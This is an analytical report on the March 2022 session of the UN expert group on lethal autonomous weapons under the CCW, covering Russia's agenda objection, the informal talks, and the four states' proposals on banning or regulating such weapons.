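# The March 2022 session of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons

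## The treaty, the expert group and its 2022 mandate

From 7 to 11 March 2022, government delegations met in Geneva to discuss what rules, if any, should govern autonomous weapons, which, once someone has activated them, select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. They met as the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE, or the Group) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil chaired the session. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine eleven days before the session opened, objected to the agenda, and the Group spent its last three days in informal talks, where it could not take decisions. One objection could have this effect because CCW states decide by consensus. What those states had agreed three months earlier also left little room for argument.

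### A framework treaty and its protocols

The CCW's full title refers to conventional weapons that "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". The convention is a framework. Its bans and restrictions are in protocols, each on one kind of weapon, which states join separately. Hertwig (2022) counted 125 parties to the framework in July 2022 but only 96 to Protocol V, which deals with explosive remnants of war. Other protocols cover incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Klare (2022) explains in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that states would ban autonomous weapons in the same way, by adding a further protocol. A state can avoid a protocol's rules by not joining it, but a government that blocks a protocol also stops other states from writing those rules in that forum.

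States that have joined the treaty are called High Contracting Parties. They meet every year, and roughly every five years they hold a Review Conference, which sets the treaty's work for the following years.

The CCW belongs to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns a few IHL rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. Legal review takes place before a weapon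 is fielded. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine for itself whether international law would prohibit its use.

### From informal meetings to eleven principles

The parties to the CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they instructed their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Three such meetings took place, one a year from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference created the GGE, which has met since 2017. The Group is "open-ended", meaning that any High Contracting Party can take part. Although it is called a group of experts, its delegations speak for their governments.

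The Group's main product before 2022 was a list of 11 guiding principles, which it adopted by consensus in 2019. The annual meeting of the parties endorsed them the same year (Iwamoto, 2023, *Trends in Discussion on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) Regulations*). Bruun sets out the most important ones in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. IHL applies to these weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Complying with the law requires some type and degree of interaction between humans and machines, and states should review the legality of new weapons.

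The principles are not binding, and they leave the hardest question open. States had agreed that people must be involved, but not how much, at what stage, or what to call that involvement. In 2021 most delegations wanted the phrase "human control", but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that refused it. States also disagreed, to a lesser extent, about legal review. India insisted that reviews are a national matter and that the Group should not prescribe how states conduct them.

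States disagree about what to call these weapons. The Group's mandate uses the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Many states prefer the wider term autonomous weapon systems (AWS), arguing that a weapon that does not kill can still violate IHL, for instance by striking civilian property. India, Israel and Russia held in 2021 that "lethal" matters and should stay. The choice of term affects how much any eventual rule would cover.

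### What consensus means

The Group decides everything by consensus. Human Rights Watch, in *An Agenda for Action* (2022), cites a 2005 UN legal opinion that defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". In theory this is looser than unanimity, which requires every state to vote in favour. Under consensus, the chair presents a text without calling a vote, and it passes if no delegation objects. A government that dislikes the text can stay silent, or record its reservations and still let it pass.

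Iwamoto draws a similar contrast, arguing that consensus presupposes some compromise and that a state that objects whenever it does not get its way treats the procedure as unanimity or a veto. Nothing in the procedure prevents this. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, observes that a single state can reject a proposal that all the others accept. The United States has defended the arrangement. According to Acheson (2021), its delegation said during the Review Conference of December 2021 that recognising differences and continuing to work until consensus is possible is "the essence of multilateralism". Acheson's account appears in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 12*, a bulletin that the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom publishes and that is openly hostile to the consensus rule.

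### The Group's failure in 2021

The Group had 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year, and its deadline was the Sixth Review Conference in mid-December. Its chair, Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, combined the states' proposals into a single paper and revised it between sessions. Bruun reports growing support for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Bruun also reports an emerging view that states should ban systems that cannot comply with IHL and regulate others according to how armed forces use them, whatever their level of autonomy.

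Pecsteen proposed an incremental approach in which the Review Conference would record existing agreement in a political declaration and give the Group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". India, Turkey and the United States found the draft declaration too far-reaching and wanted it to keep to language already agreed. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought a declaration that merely repeated the guiding principles would misrepresent how far the talks had come. Some delegations worried that the word "instrument" in the proposed mandate favoured a treaty as the outcome, while Russia wanted only to renew the 2019 mandate.

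On the last day, 8 December, most of the substance was removed from the draft. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), an account by a coalition of campaign groups, blames a few states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. Bruun writes that many delegations saw Russia in particular as the obstacle. The report the Group adopted was only a few paragraphs long. It recorded that "no consensus was reached" on conclusions or recommendations, and it proposed no future mandate. The substantive sections were kept only in a "Chairperson's summary", which Pecsteen issued on his own responsibility and which did not commit any government to anything. According to Acheson, Russia objected the following week even to references to that summary in the Review Conference's texts.

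### The case for a treaty and the case against

The disagreement that the Group passed on to the Review Conference was partly about what IHL already requires. Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that distinction and proportionality call for value judgements that people cannot hand over to machines. Proportionality, for example, requires weighing expected civilian deaths against a military advantage. France, Japan, Russia and the United States answered that IHL contains no explicit requirement of human involvement, and that giving some tasks to machines may be lawful and may even improve compliance. The text of the law does not settle this, because its rules address commanders and states, and states drafted them when only people could make these decisions.

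A second disagreement concerned the weapons' consequences. Supporters of a treaty feared that algorithms would carry social bias into targeting, that nobody would be held responsible for unlawful deaths, and that the weapons would spread to actors with little regard for the law. Several also held that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself, however accurate the machine is. The United States pointed to greater precision and better protection for soldiers. Both sides relied largely on prediction because there was little combat use to study. Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) mentions a UN panel's report that a first autonomous drone attack may already have happened in Libya.

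States drew opposite conclusions about timing from the lack of experience. Some saw it as a reason to wait and warned against premature regulation. But Switzerland's disarmament ambassador, Felix Baumann, said that at the present rate technology "risks overtaking our deliberations".

Opponents of a treaty also differed among themselves. Russia held that existing IHL is sufficient and opposed any new rules, though it could accept a non-binding manual or compendium. The United States wanted something new but voluntary. On 2 December its delegate Josh Dorosin proposed a non-binding code of conduct, which he said "would help states promote responsible behaviour and compliance with international law", as AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reported. Portugal suggested a compendium of how existing law applies. Some delegations resisted that idea, fearing that a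 compendium would suggest existing law was enough.

### The Sixth Review Conference

The Sixth Review Conference met in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021 and declined to open negotiations. The size of the majority in favour of negotiations is harder to establish than the campaign literature suggests. Human Rights Watch (2021), a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, listed 40 countries that had called for new international law, though China had called only for a ban on use. That is about a third of the treaty's members, and the claim of a majority depends on adding joint statements by regional groups and by the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than 100 states. Still, Bruun, who was not writing for a campaign, also concludes that most delegations wanted a more ambitious mandate than they got. Sources differ on which states stood in the way. All of them list Russia and the United States,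 and some list India, Israel or the United Kingdom.

The compromise text came out of closed consultations and went before one of the conference's main committees on 16 December. According to Acheson, nearly every delegation that spoke regretted the text's lack of ambition and said it would join a consensus only in a spirit of flexibility. As the theory of consensus describes, unhappy states held back their objections, and in this case they were the states that wanted more. Austria warned that such a broad mandate could lead to protracted discussion, and said the logic of "something being better than nothing" was not very convincing on such an urgent subject. Palestine argued that delay is not neutral, because it gives weapons developers time.

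On the final day, Switzerland and 15 other states, including Brazil, warned against abuse of the consensus practice. They said a government should use it to defend its own position only "responsibly and seldom", and as a last resort. Brazil, which would provide the Group's next chair, also joined Chile and Mexico in a statement that, Klare reports, made explicit their willingness to consider a route to a treaty outside the CCW.

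### The mandate for 2022

The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) reproduces the operative words of the mandate in full. The Group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols and "other options related to the normative and operational framework". It was also to draw on legal, military and technological expertise. International law, in particular the UN Charter and IHL, and "relevant ethical perspectives" were to guide the work.

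The mandate's wording left room for both binding and voluntary measures. States that wanted a treaty could cite the existing protocols and submit a draft of a new one, while states that preferred voluntary good practices could propose those as one of the "other options". By March, states had submitted both kinds of proposal. The mandate did not instruct the group to negotiate, however, and Klare reports that experts thought it gave no basis for substantive work on a binding measure.

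The rest of the mandate was procedural, and in March the procedure mattered more than the substance. The Group had to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus, under the Review Conference's rules of procedure. It had ten days, half as many as in 2021, although most delegations would have preferred 15 or 20. The conference divided them into two sessions, 7 to 11 March and 25 to 29 July, and decided that delegations would meet in person. Meeting conditions were already a sensitive matter because Russia had blocked all CCW work under pandemic conditions, a deadlock that Hertwig says lasted until April 2021. The mandate also provided that the "widest possible participation of all High Contracting Parties is to be promoted", in line with the goals of the CCW's sponsorship programme, which helps delegates from poorer countries to attend.

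The parties were also to choose the chair by consensus, through a written silence procedure, in which the organisers circulate a proposal that takes effect unless a state objects in writing by a deadline. No state objected, and on 11 February 2022 the parties designated Damico, Brazil's special representative to the Conference on Disarmament, which left him a little over three weeks to prepare.

On 24 February Russia invaded Ukraine. The UN General Assembly met in an emergency special session and on 2 March adopted a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw its forces immediately, completely and unconditionally. The official record, *Aggression against Ukraine* (UN General Assembly, 2022), gives the vote as 141 for and 5 against, with 35 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea, Eritrea and Syria voted with Russia (UN News, *General Assembly resolution demands end to Russian offensive in Ukraine*,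 2022). The Assembly could adopt the resolution over Russia's opposition because it needed only a two-thirds majority, whereas the Group, whose session opened in Geneva five days later, could act only if no state objected.

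## How Russia's objection turned a formal session into an informal one

Ambassador Damico opened the session on Monday 7 March in the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, addressed the delegates in a video statement. The Group then had to adopt its agenda. This is usually a formality, but as a decision it needs consensus, and Russia objected. Without an agenda, the Group could not formally take up the proposals states had submitted.

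### Two days of procedural argument

On the first day, most delegations condemned Russia in their statements. The Russian delegation responded forcefully and asked the Group to postpone the meeting, arguing, among other things, that Western sanctions discriminated against it (Boulanin 2023, citing the UN recording).

The dispute over the agenda continued through Tuesday and also became an argument about the war. According to Acheson's *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (2022), the French ambassador described the shelling of Ukrainian cities, the refugees and the killing of children, and insisted that he was speaking "clinically, coldly, without anger".

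The sittings became shorter as the deadlock went on. The United Nations' online timetable for the session, *2022 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2022), lists the usual three hours for Monday morning (10:00 to 13:00), just under two hours for Tuesday afternoon (15:00 to 16:55) and 20 minutes for Wednesday morning (10:40 to 11:00). UN Web TV's recording, *5th Meeting, 1st Session Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), lasts ten minutes and 17 seconds. If the Group held two meetings a day, its fifth was on Wednesday morning, and delegates also held a Tuesday morning meeting that these timetable entries omit. The entries may also show scheduled times rather than actual ones.

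### Russia's claim of discrimination

According to Boulanin, Russia complained that some of its experts could not fly directly from Moscow to Geneva because of the sanctions. Published accounts quote almost nothing its delegates said in March. But Russian officials had made a similar argument a week earlier, when Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov cancelled a trip to Geneva, where he was to address the Human Rights Council and the Conference on Disarmament in person on 1 March. Russia's mission blamed "an unprecedented ban on his flight" through the airspace of several EU countries, The Moscow Times (2022) reported. The Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that the UN and its secretary-general "are obliged to ensure the arrival of delegations", according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

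Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, made this argument most fully in an interview with the newspaper *Izvestia*, reproduced in Embassy Life's *Interview of the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*. He argued that a UN meeting is not a matter of bilateral relations, so European governments had no right to keep a minister away from one, and he called the decision illegal. He also raised the question of whether Russia should take the episode into account in its dealings with UN bodies. The interview suggests that Russia was already considering a response in other UN forums, although neither he nor Zakharova was talking about autonomous weapons.

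The complaint had some substance. The Group was meeting only in person, under a mandate that called for the widest possible participation, and at least one UN body had just accepted that Russians could not travel. On 3 March the Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights, postponed its review of Russia. It regretted that the 30-member delegation could not come to Geneva, according to a UN statement in Scoop's *Russia* (2022). But that review was about Russia alone, and the committee had little to discuss without the Russians. The Group had dozens of other delegations in the room, as well as Russian diplomats who could speak.

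Most delegations rejected the claim, and Acheson reports three of the replies:

- Germany said that Ukraine was the victim, not Russia, and that the sanctions were a consequence of an illegal war. Travel from Moscow had become less convenient but not impossible, and sending nobody from the capital was the Russian delegation's own deliberate choice.
- Switzerland said that it had no travel restrictions that would stop Russian officials from entering the country.
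- The United Kingdom recalled that COVID travel restrictions had kept it and a few other states away from the Review Conference in December 2021, and that it had not held up the conference as a result.

The Swiss reply answered only part of the complaint, because it dealt with entry to the country and not with closed airspace. Germany's reply went further. Lavrov had planned to arrive on an official aircraft, which the bans kept out, whereas an expert could take a longer route on a commercial flight. Boulanin notes that Russia sent a full delegation in July, although the EU had not lifted its ban on Russian aircraft. Time may have been a real difficulty in March, since the session opened only about a week after the airspace closed, and this was an argument for a short postponement. But the British example shows that a state could miss a more important meeting, the one that set the Group's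 mandate, without preventing the others from holding it.

Portugal said there were real problems of inclusion elsewhere. Only three women had spoken on the first day, and only one of them represented a state. Other delegations worried more about the forum itself. Ireland warned that the CCW's loss of credibility would deepen into a crisis if individual delegations continued to "weaponise procedural issues" to prevent substantive discussion. New Zealand said that the Group's inability to manage the situation "must look increasingly bizarre" to the outside world.

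### Informal mode and the end of the webcast

On Wednesday 9 March Damico turned the session into an informal meeting. The normal rules of procedure do not apply to such meetings, so delegations could discuss their proposals without first adopting an agenda. Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* and Boulanin both describe the change as the chair's initiative. Acheson puts more emphasis on Russia's role, reporting that it would allow substantive talks only in informal mode. Both descriptions can be true, since Damico had few other ways to save the remaining three days. According to Boulanin, the Russian delegation then spoke little, and only to answer remarks about Ukraine.

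Delegations could not take decisions in informal mode, and their statements did not go on the official record. The public also lost access when the webcast and recording stopped, although the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, had announced that it would broadcast the session live. Stop Killer Robots says that it asked for the stream to continue, that Damico supported the request and that Russia refused. The campaign does not explain how one delegation could still block the stream once the formal rules no longer applied. Perhaps Damico gave way because he needed Russia to let the informal talks go ahead.

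Campaigners already in Geneva could still attend and speak, but officials in national capitals, journalists and organisations without people in the city could no longer follow the talks. The same lack of formal protection hurt campaigners more in November 2022, at an informal meeting during that year's conference of the parties. Russia again demanded that they leave, and this time the chair asked them to go, Stop Killer Robots reported.

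The EU's diplomatic service confirmed the main points in a statement from the closed days, *EU lines to take* (EEAS, 2022), dated 10 March. The EU "deeply" regretted working "in an informal mode only" because, it said, formal discussions put official views on record, make the talks transparent and include international organisations and civil society. It also regretted losing two days to procedural issues "that fall outside the scope of the Convention".

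There is little other evidence of what happened from 9 to 11 March. UN records give the dates, the informal format and the times of some sittings, but not what delegates said. Acheson's organisation, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lost access when the webcast ended, and Acheson acknowledges relying on second-hand accounts from then on. The evidence for the replies to Russia is stronger because delegates made them during the two days of procedural argument, when the webcast was still running, although the detailed account of them is also Acheson's. Only Stop Killer Robots reports that Damico wanted to keep the stream. Acheson agrees that the webcast ended at Russia's insistence, but the League is a member of Stop Killer Robots, so this is not independent confirmation. The account by Iwamoto, an academic, is not independent either, because it cites Acheson's bulletin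 as the source for the March session.

Damico closed the session on Friday 11 March. That afternoon, while the Group still had no agenda, Switzerland read out a joint statement for 23 states on what the Group's work should cover.

### How much time the Group lost

Stop Killer Robots told the meeting that states had spent "20 per cent of the allocated time for discussions this year" on whether to adopt the first agenda item. That is two of the Group's ten days for 2022, and 40 per cent of the March session. Both percentages count whole calendar days, though the timetable suggests that delegates did not sit for two full days.

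The figure is a fair measure of the time the Group lost for substantive discussion, though it may be slightly low. If the 20-minute entry for Wednesday morning is accurate and complete, the Group lost most of that morning too, and substantive talks are unlikely to have begun before the three-hour sitting that afternoon. The Group lost more formal working time, because it held no formal discussion of the proposals on any of the five days in March. That left only the five days in July, when it also had to write and agree its report.

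### The July dispute over the record of March

The status of the March talks became an issue again when the Group drafted its report. On 28 July, the second-to-last day of the July session, Russia asked for the report to say that nobody had objected to holding most of the March meeting informally. Acheson (2022), in *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum*, reports that almost every other participant had spent two days objecting. Russia also wanted the report to list 25 and 26 July as the only days of substantive discussion in 2022. Other delegations pointed to the March talks, online consultations in the spring and the rest of the July session. Russia replied that the report could not include the March discussions because they had been informal. The United States proposed explaining that they were informal because Russia had blocked the agenda, but Russia objected to that too.

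Russia's position had some logic, since informal talks leave no official record for a report to summarise. States themselves are unsure of the rules on this. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025* describes how Brazil, Indonesia and Russia all said it was unclear whether the final report of a UN working group on cyber security would take note of statements made in informal mode. But in the Group, Russia was asking others to leave out the March talks because they were informal, even though its own objection had made them informal.

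The UN report that the Group adopted by consensus on 29 July has one sentence on the matter, which records that the meetings from 9 to 11 March took place in "an informal format" but gives no reason for the change. The report also shows that the Group adopted its agenda and confirmed its rules of procedure on 25 July, more than four months after the session opened. A reader could infer from the report alone that something had gone wrong in March, but not what it was or who was responsible.

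Iwamoto thinks the sentence about informal meetings reflects Russia's demands and means that the March discussions do not count as official. The rest of the report partly supports this reading. It dates discussion of the main agenda item, on proposals, to the plenary meetings of 25 and 26 July, the dates Russia wanted. But it leaves out Russia's claim that nobody had objected, and it mentions the informal consultations that Damico held between the sessions. Its list of documents includes the three proposals that states discussed in March, although Boulanin's table dates the official versions to 8 August, after both sessions had ended. The list of participants combines both sessions, so it cannot show how many Russian experts were missing in March.

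### The consensus rule or Russia's conduct

Acheson argues that Russia's tactics "were only possible" because the CCW works by consensus. Stop Killer Robots likewise blames the rules of procedure for letting one delegation prevail over the majority. Both want states to negotiate a treaty in another forum, and their criticism of the consensus rule supports that aim. The EU, which called the CCW "the relevant international forum" in its March statement, criticised the issues raised rather than the rule.

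Other meetings help test the two explanations. The same consensus rule applied in December 2021, when the United Kingdom could not attend but let the conference proceed, and on 25 July 2022, when the Group adopted its agenda on the first day while the war in Ukraine continued. The rule therefore produces a deadlock only when a government chooses to use it. Russia had also caused procedural delays before the invasion and the airspace bans. Arms Control Association (2022) reported that at a planning session on 7 February for a new UN group on threats in space, Russia raised so many objections that the group postponed its formal opening. Its complaints included too little time to prepare and the terms on which civil society could take part. This makes it less likely that closed airspace was the whole reason for the March objection.

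Russia's conduct does not fully explain the change either, since its opposition had not stopped the General Assembly's resolution on Ukraine a few days earlier. How the chair frames a question can also affect who benefits from the consensus rule. In July, Russia tried to prevent a campaign group from commenting on the draft report. Damico ruled that the group could speak and treated Russia's continued objection as a challenge to his ruling. Iwamoto reports that the ruling stood because there was no consensus to overturn it. It is harder for a chair to save an agenda this way, because the Group must agree to adopt it.

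The campaigners are therefore right that the rule made the March blockage possible, but Russia chose to use it. Their case against the rule is stronger for a treaty, because Russia "isn't alone" in resisting regulation, as Scientific American's *AI-Influenced Weapons Need Better Regulation* points out. None of the accounts of March describes the United States, India or Israel blocking the agenda, but any of the three could block a treaty text.

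## What the written proposals would have banned, limited and allowed

Delegations discussed three written proposals during the three informal days. Switzerland's joint statement for 23 states, which later became a working paper, was a fourth. Two of the four, one from six states led by the United States and one from the United Kingdom, offered voluntary guidance on applying existing law. A proposal from ten states called for a new CCW protocol. The joint statement called for bans and limits without naming a legal form.

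Accounts from the spring sometimes use different paragraph numbers from the official August versions, which the UN labelled WP.1 to WP.4. In June, for instance, France referred to paragraph 25 of the six-state paper in a discussion of risk assessment (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 5*, 2022), but in the August text that subject begins at paragraph 31. The substance seems to have changed little. The statement that Switzerland (2022) read out on 11 March matches the August version point for point, with numbers one lower. Anand and Puscas (2022), two researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, compared the other three papers before the July session. Their *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes the same main clauses as the August texts contain, but does not discuss an important paragraph of the ten-state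 paper, paragraph 18.

### Voluntary guidance from six states and from the United Kingdom

Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States took much of their *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022) from texts that CCW states had already agreed. They reprinted the 11 guiding principles and noted the origin of many later paragraphs. Under paragraph 16, states must not use a weapon that causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, that is inherently indiscriminate, or that nobody could use in accordance with IHL.

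Paragraph 17 applies the same idea to design. States must not design weapons to attack civilians, to cause civilian harm that would always be excessive, or to carry out attacks for which the human command would not be responsible. Any weapon they develop must also have effects they can anticipate and control as far as distinction and proportionality require. The first three rules depend largely on what the designer intends. A weapon whose software mistakes civilian cars for military ones was not designed to attack civilians, so only the rule on predictable effects or the general ban in paragraph 16 could exclude it.

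The rest is mostly good practice, such as realistic testing, understandable controls, training, rules of engagement and investigating incidents. Under paragraph 36, states "intend to" implement all this "as appropriate" in their national systems and to share their experience voluntarily.

Japan's ambassador, Ichiro Ogasawara, made the sponsors' case on 9 March (Japan, 2022). He argued that eight years of talks had produced real agreement on some issues, such as how IHL applies, and that the paper turned this into a "practical and meaningful deliverable". He told the states that wanted a treaty that the paper did not contradict their position and would be a useful reference if treaty negotiations ever began. According to Acheson's second-hand account, several delegations considered the paper a reasonable compromise.

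Many others found the paper far too permissive. New Zealand reportedly said that the sponsors had drawn heavily on the 2021 chair's summary but left out important elements, especially prohibitions and restrictions. The August text does contain prohibitions, though they add little to what IHL already forbids. New Zealand also said that the paper seemed to permit weapons that select targets without a human operator. Paragraph 11 supports this reading, since it describes cases in which the operator relies on autonomous functions to select and engage targets with lethal force and "does not identify a specific target or targets" before activation. The sponsors do not ban such weapons, but write that the paper's good practices may be particularly relevant to them.

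Stop Killer Robots told the meeting that a voluntary framework would create an environment that "green lights" autonomous weapons without setting the necessary limits. *Interventions by Article 36 at the UN CCW GGE* (Moyes, 2022), from a member organisation of the campaign, made the narrower complaint that some proposals discussed "risk mitigation" without describing the risks. This is a little harsh on the six states, whose August text lists unintended engagements, loss of control and proliferation, though it does not explain how they arise. Moyes also pointed out that the same paper treats unintended bias in artificial intelligence as a possible cause of strikes on civilians. He asked how a state could lawfully field such a system, given that IHL requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

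The United Kingdom also proposed a voluntary document, but a much longer one. Its *Group of Governmental Experts document on the application of International Humanitarian Law* (2022) proposes that the Group write a manual on how the law applies at each stage of a weapon's life, from the political decision to develop it to the analysis of its use in battle. The models for the manual include the Montreux Document on private military companies and the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations. The plan grew out of the compendium that Portugal and others had suggested.

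The United Kingdom, in its outline of the manual, is more specific than the six states about what the law requires of people. It says that distinction requires the ability to "observe, recognise and exercise situational judgement", and that whoever decides on an attack must understand its context in order to judge proportionality. Most of the practical sections, however, consist of questions, including what failure rate in testing is acceptable, whether a weapon that continues to learn needs a new legal review, whether operational limits are needed at all, and where human control must be "present or absent".

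The United Kingdom presented the manual as a realistic outcome that would put general principles into practice and leave room for legitimate AI development. It acknowledged that the work would be slow if delegates wrote only during the Group's meetings, and suggested sub-groups and a panel of perhaps 15 to 20 independent experts. Where states could not agree, the manual could list their different practices, as long as each aimed at compliance with IHL.

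Some delegations supported the plan. Several others thought it possibly useful but wholly insufficient, because it assumed that states would develop and use these weapons. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the questions but argued against the plan, saying that states would not need to ask them if the law were settled. It added that answering them through national policy would produce different standards around the world. The British fallback of listing different practices lends some support to this objection.

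### The roadmap to a protocol and the 23-state paper

Midway through the session, Argentina and nine other states submitted a third proposal, *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which set out three steps. The Group would first formally recognise the points on which delegations already agreed, then elaborate them in a report to the annual meeting of CCW parties, and finally recommend that the meeting give the next expert group a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The Philippines explained that the plan began with recording existing agreement because a few opponents had prevented this in 2021. But the Group would still have needed those opponents' consent for each step.

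Sources differ on how many states were behind the roadmap. Acheson attributes it to a "Group of 13", while Stop Killer Robots refers to ten states but names 12. The campaign probably confused the roadmap with a separate written commentary calling for a legally binding instrument, which came from the roadmap's ten sponsors plus Ecuador and Peru. The submissions on UNODA's meeting page and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) list the same sponsors for each document.

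The roadmap is the only one of the four papers that defines meaningful human control. It says such control must allow a person to judge whether an attack's effects are morally and legally acceptable, and must ensure that a human user is responsible for those effects. This requires human judgement, meaning that people make the decisions about using a weapon, and human intervention, meaning that operators can supervise the weapon, direct or prevent its actions, and shut it down. The six states refer only to "control" and human command.

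Paragraph 21 of the ten states' proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack outside a responsible human chain of command, and those whose use cannot comply with IHL or the "dictates of public conscience". The second ground includes weapons that cannot tell civilians from combatants. The paragraph joins the two grounds with "and", so read literally, it would ban only weapons that meet both. The states probably meant either ground to be enough, since the literal reading would allow some weapons that IHL already forbids.

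A few delegations repeated their opposition to any binding instrument, and a minority thought it too early to discuss any specific proposals. South Korea had co-sponsored a proposal but said that common understanding was still at an early stage. Israel wanted only "informed" discussion and asked delegations to "avoid apocalyptic imagery". Acheson notes that both countries are developing autonomous weapons.

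All ten sponsors of the roadmap also joined the paper that Switzerland presented on the final afternoon. Switzerland called it a set of "sign posts" for judging past, current and future proposals, and said it excluded none of them. In it, Argentina and 22 other states (2022) hold that weapons which select and engage targets "without any human control" would be unlawful and ethically questionable. They would commit to work together to prohibit weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements, and to agree limits on the rest. They accept voluntary measures to build confidence, but not as "a replacement" for international rules.

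The paper came too late for much debate, and Acheson records no objections to it. Later accounts make it sound stronger than it is. Acheson summarises one passage as a call for "rules, limits, and prohibitions", but the actual wording is "rules, limits and other measures". Boulanin lists the paper among those that expressly call for a legally binding instrument, but it does not contain the phrase "legally binding". The vaguer wording may have helped the paper attract 23 sponsors.

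### Shared clauses and different limits

The six-state paper and the roadmap share more text than their sponsors' positions would suggest. The first three design rules in paragraph 17 of the six-state paper reappear almost word for word in paragraph 23 of the roadmap. The roadmap came later, so it probably copied them. It leaves out the fourth rule, on anticipating and controlling a weapon's effects.

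Anand and Puscas show that the proposals prohibit different activities. The six states' proposal covers developing and using a forbidden weapon. The 23 states add deployment, and the ten also add production, possession, acquisition and transfer. A state that sold such a weapon without having developed or used it would therefore break the ban in the ten states' roadmap but not the six states' rules on design and use.

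The roadmap also repeats the description in paragraph 11 of the six states' paper, with a slight change in wording, but draws the opposite conclusion from it. Its paragraph 18 places weapons of this kind "by definition outside the scope of meaningful human control". The six states refer to a "system operator" who has not identified a target, whereas in the roadmap "the system" has not identified one. This looks like a copying error, because human control depends on whether a person has chosen the target.

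Three of the papers list similar limits on how armed forces may use autonomous weapons:

| | Six states, paragraph 35 | Argentina and nine other states, paragraph 33 | Argentina and 22 other states, paragraph 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Limits on or control of target types | Control of target types | Limits on target types |
| Time and space | Duration, area and scale | Duration and area | Duration, area and scale |
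| Stopping the weapon | Self-destruct or self-deactivation | The same, plus procedures for trained operators to switch functions on or off | Human control that allows timely intervention and deactivation |
| Status | Measures that states "can" take | Measures that "may" reduce harm | Examples of limits that states would commit to agree |

None of the three sets a maximum time or area. The roadmap is hardly stricter on these limits than the six-state paper, since both treat them as optional ways to reduce risk. The 23 states come closer to an obligation, but they would only commit to agreeing on limits later. The United Kingdom leaves open whether any limits are needed.

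### One weapon under the four papers

The following example is hypothetical and does not come from any of the papers. A commander launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles until it finds a target. For two hours, it is to attack any vehicle within a set area that matches the profile of a certain military truck. The commander does not know which trucks will come, or whether any will.

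The munition fits paragraph 11 of the six states' paper exactly, and they would allow it if the commander could use it within IHL. They recommend all three of its restrictions, on target type, area and duration. Over empty desert, these could well be enough to comply with IHL. Near a town where civilians drive similar trucks, the attack might violate distinction or proportionality, but the paper gives no test for how reliable the target profile must be or how long the munition may operate.

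It also leaves open when the commander has to make the legal judgement. Moyes raised this difficulty when he asked what should count as "an attack" in law. If the whole two-hour mission is one attack, the commander can weigh the expected civilian harm once, before launch. If every strike is a separate attack, someone has to judge each one, and there may be nobody watching when the munition detects a truck.

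The summary of the law in the British proposal suggests that the commander must understand the situation in which the strike takes place. The United Kingdom does not say whether knowledge from before the launch is enough, though the British manual might eventually settle this. The proposal leaves the Group to discuss when a commander should abort.

Under the roadmap, the munition is outside meaningful human control because nobody has identified a specific target. Paragraph 24 recognises a need for rules to ensure that states use all weapons with autonomous functions under such control. Together, these provisions amount to a ban, but paragraph 21 does not list weapons of this kind among its prohibitions. The optional limits on targets, duration and area in paragraph 33 also make little sense unless some weapons of this kind remain in use. It is also unclear whether the result would change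 if an operator watched the video feed and could call off a strike. That would meet the definition of human intervention, but paragraph 18 makes no exception for it. The sponsors called their outline provisional, and negotiators would have had to resolve the contradiction.

The 23 states would probably regulate the munition. It is under some human control because a person has set its profile, area and time, and the limits the states suggest include these settings. They would also want someone to be able to intervene in time, which could rule out a munition that loses its radio link after launch. They would want to prohibit the munition if its sensors were too unreliable for the commander to predict what it would hit.

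### A common structure and the dispute over its form

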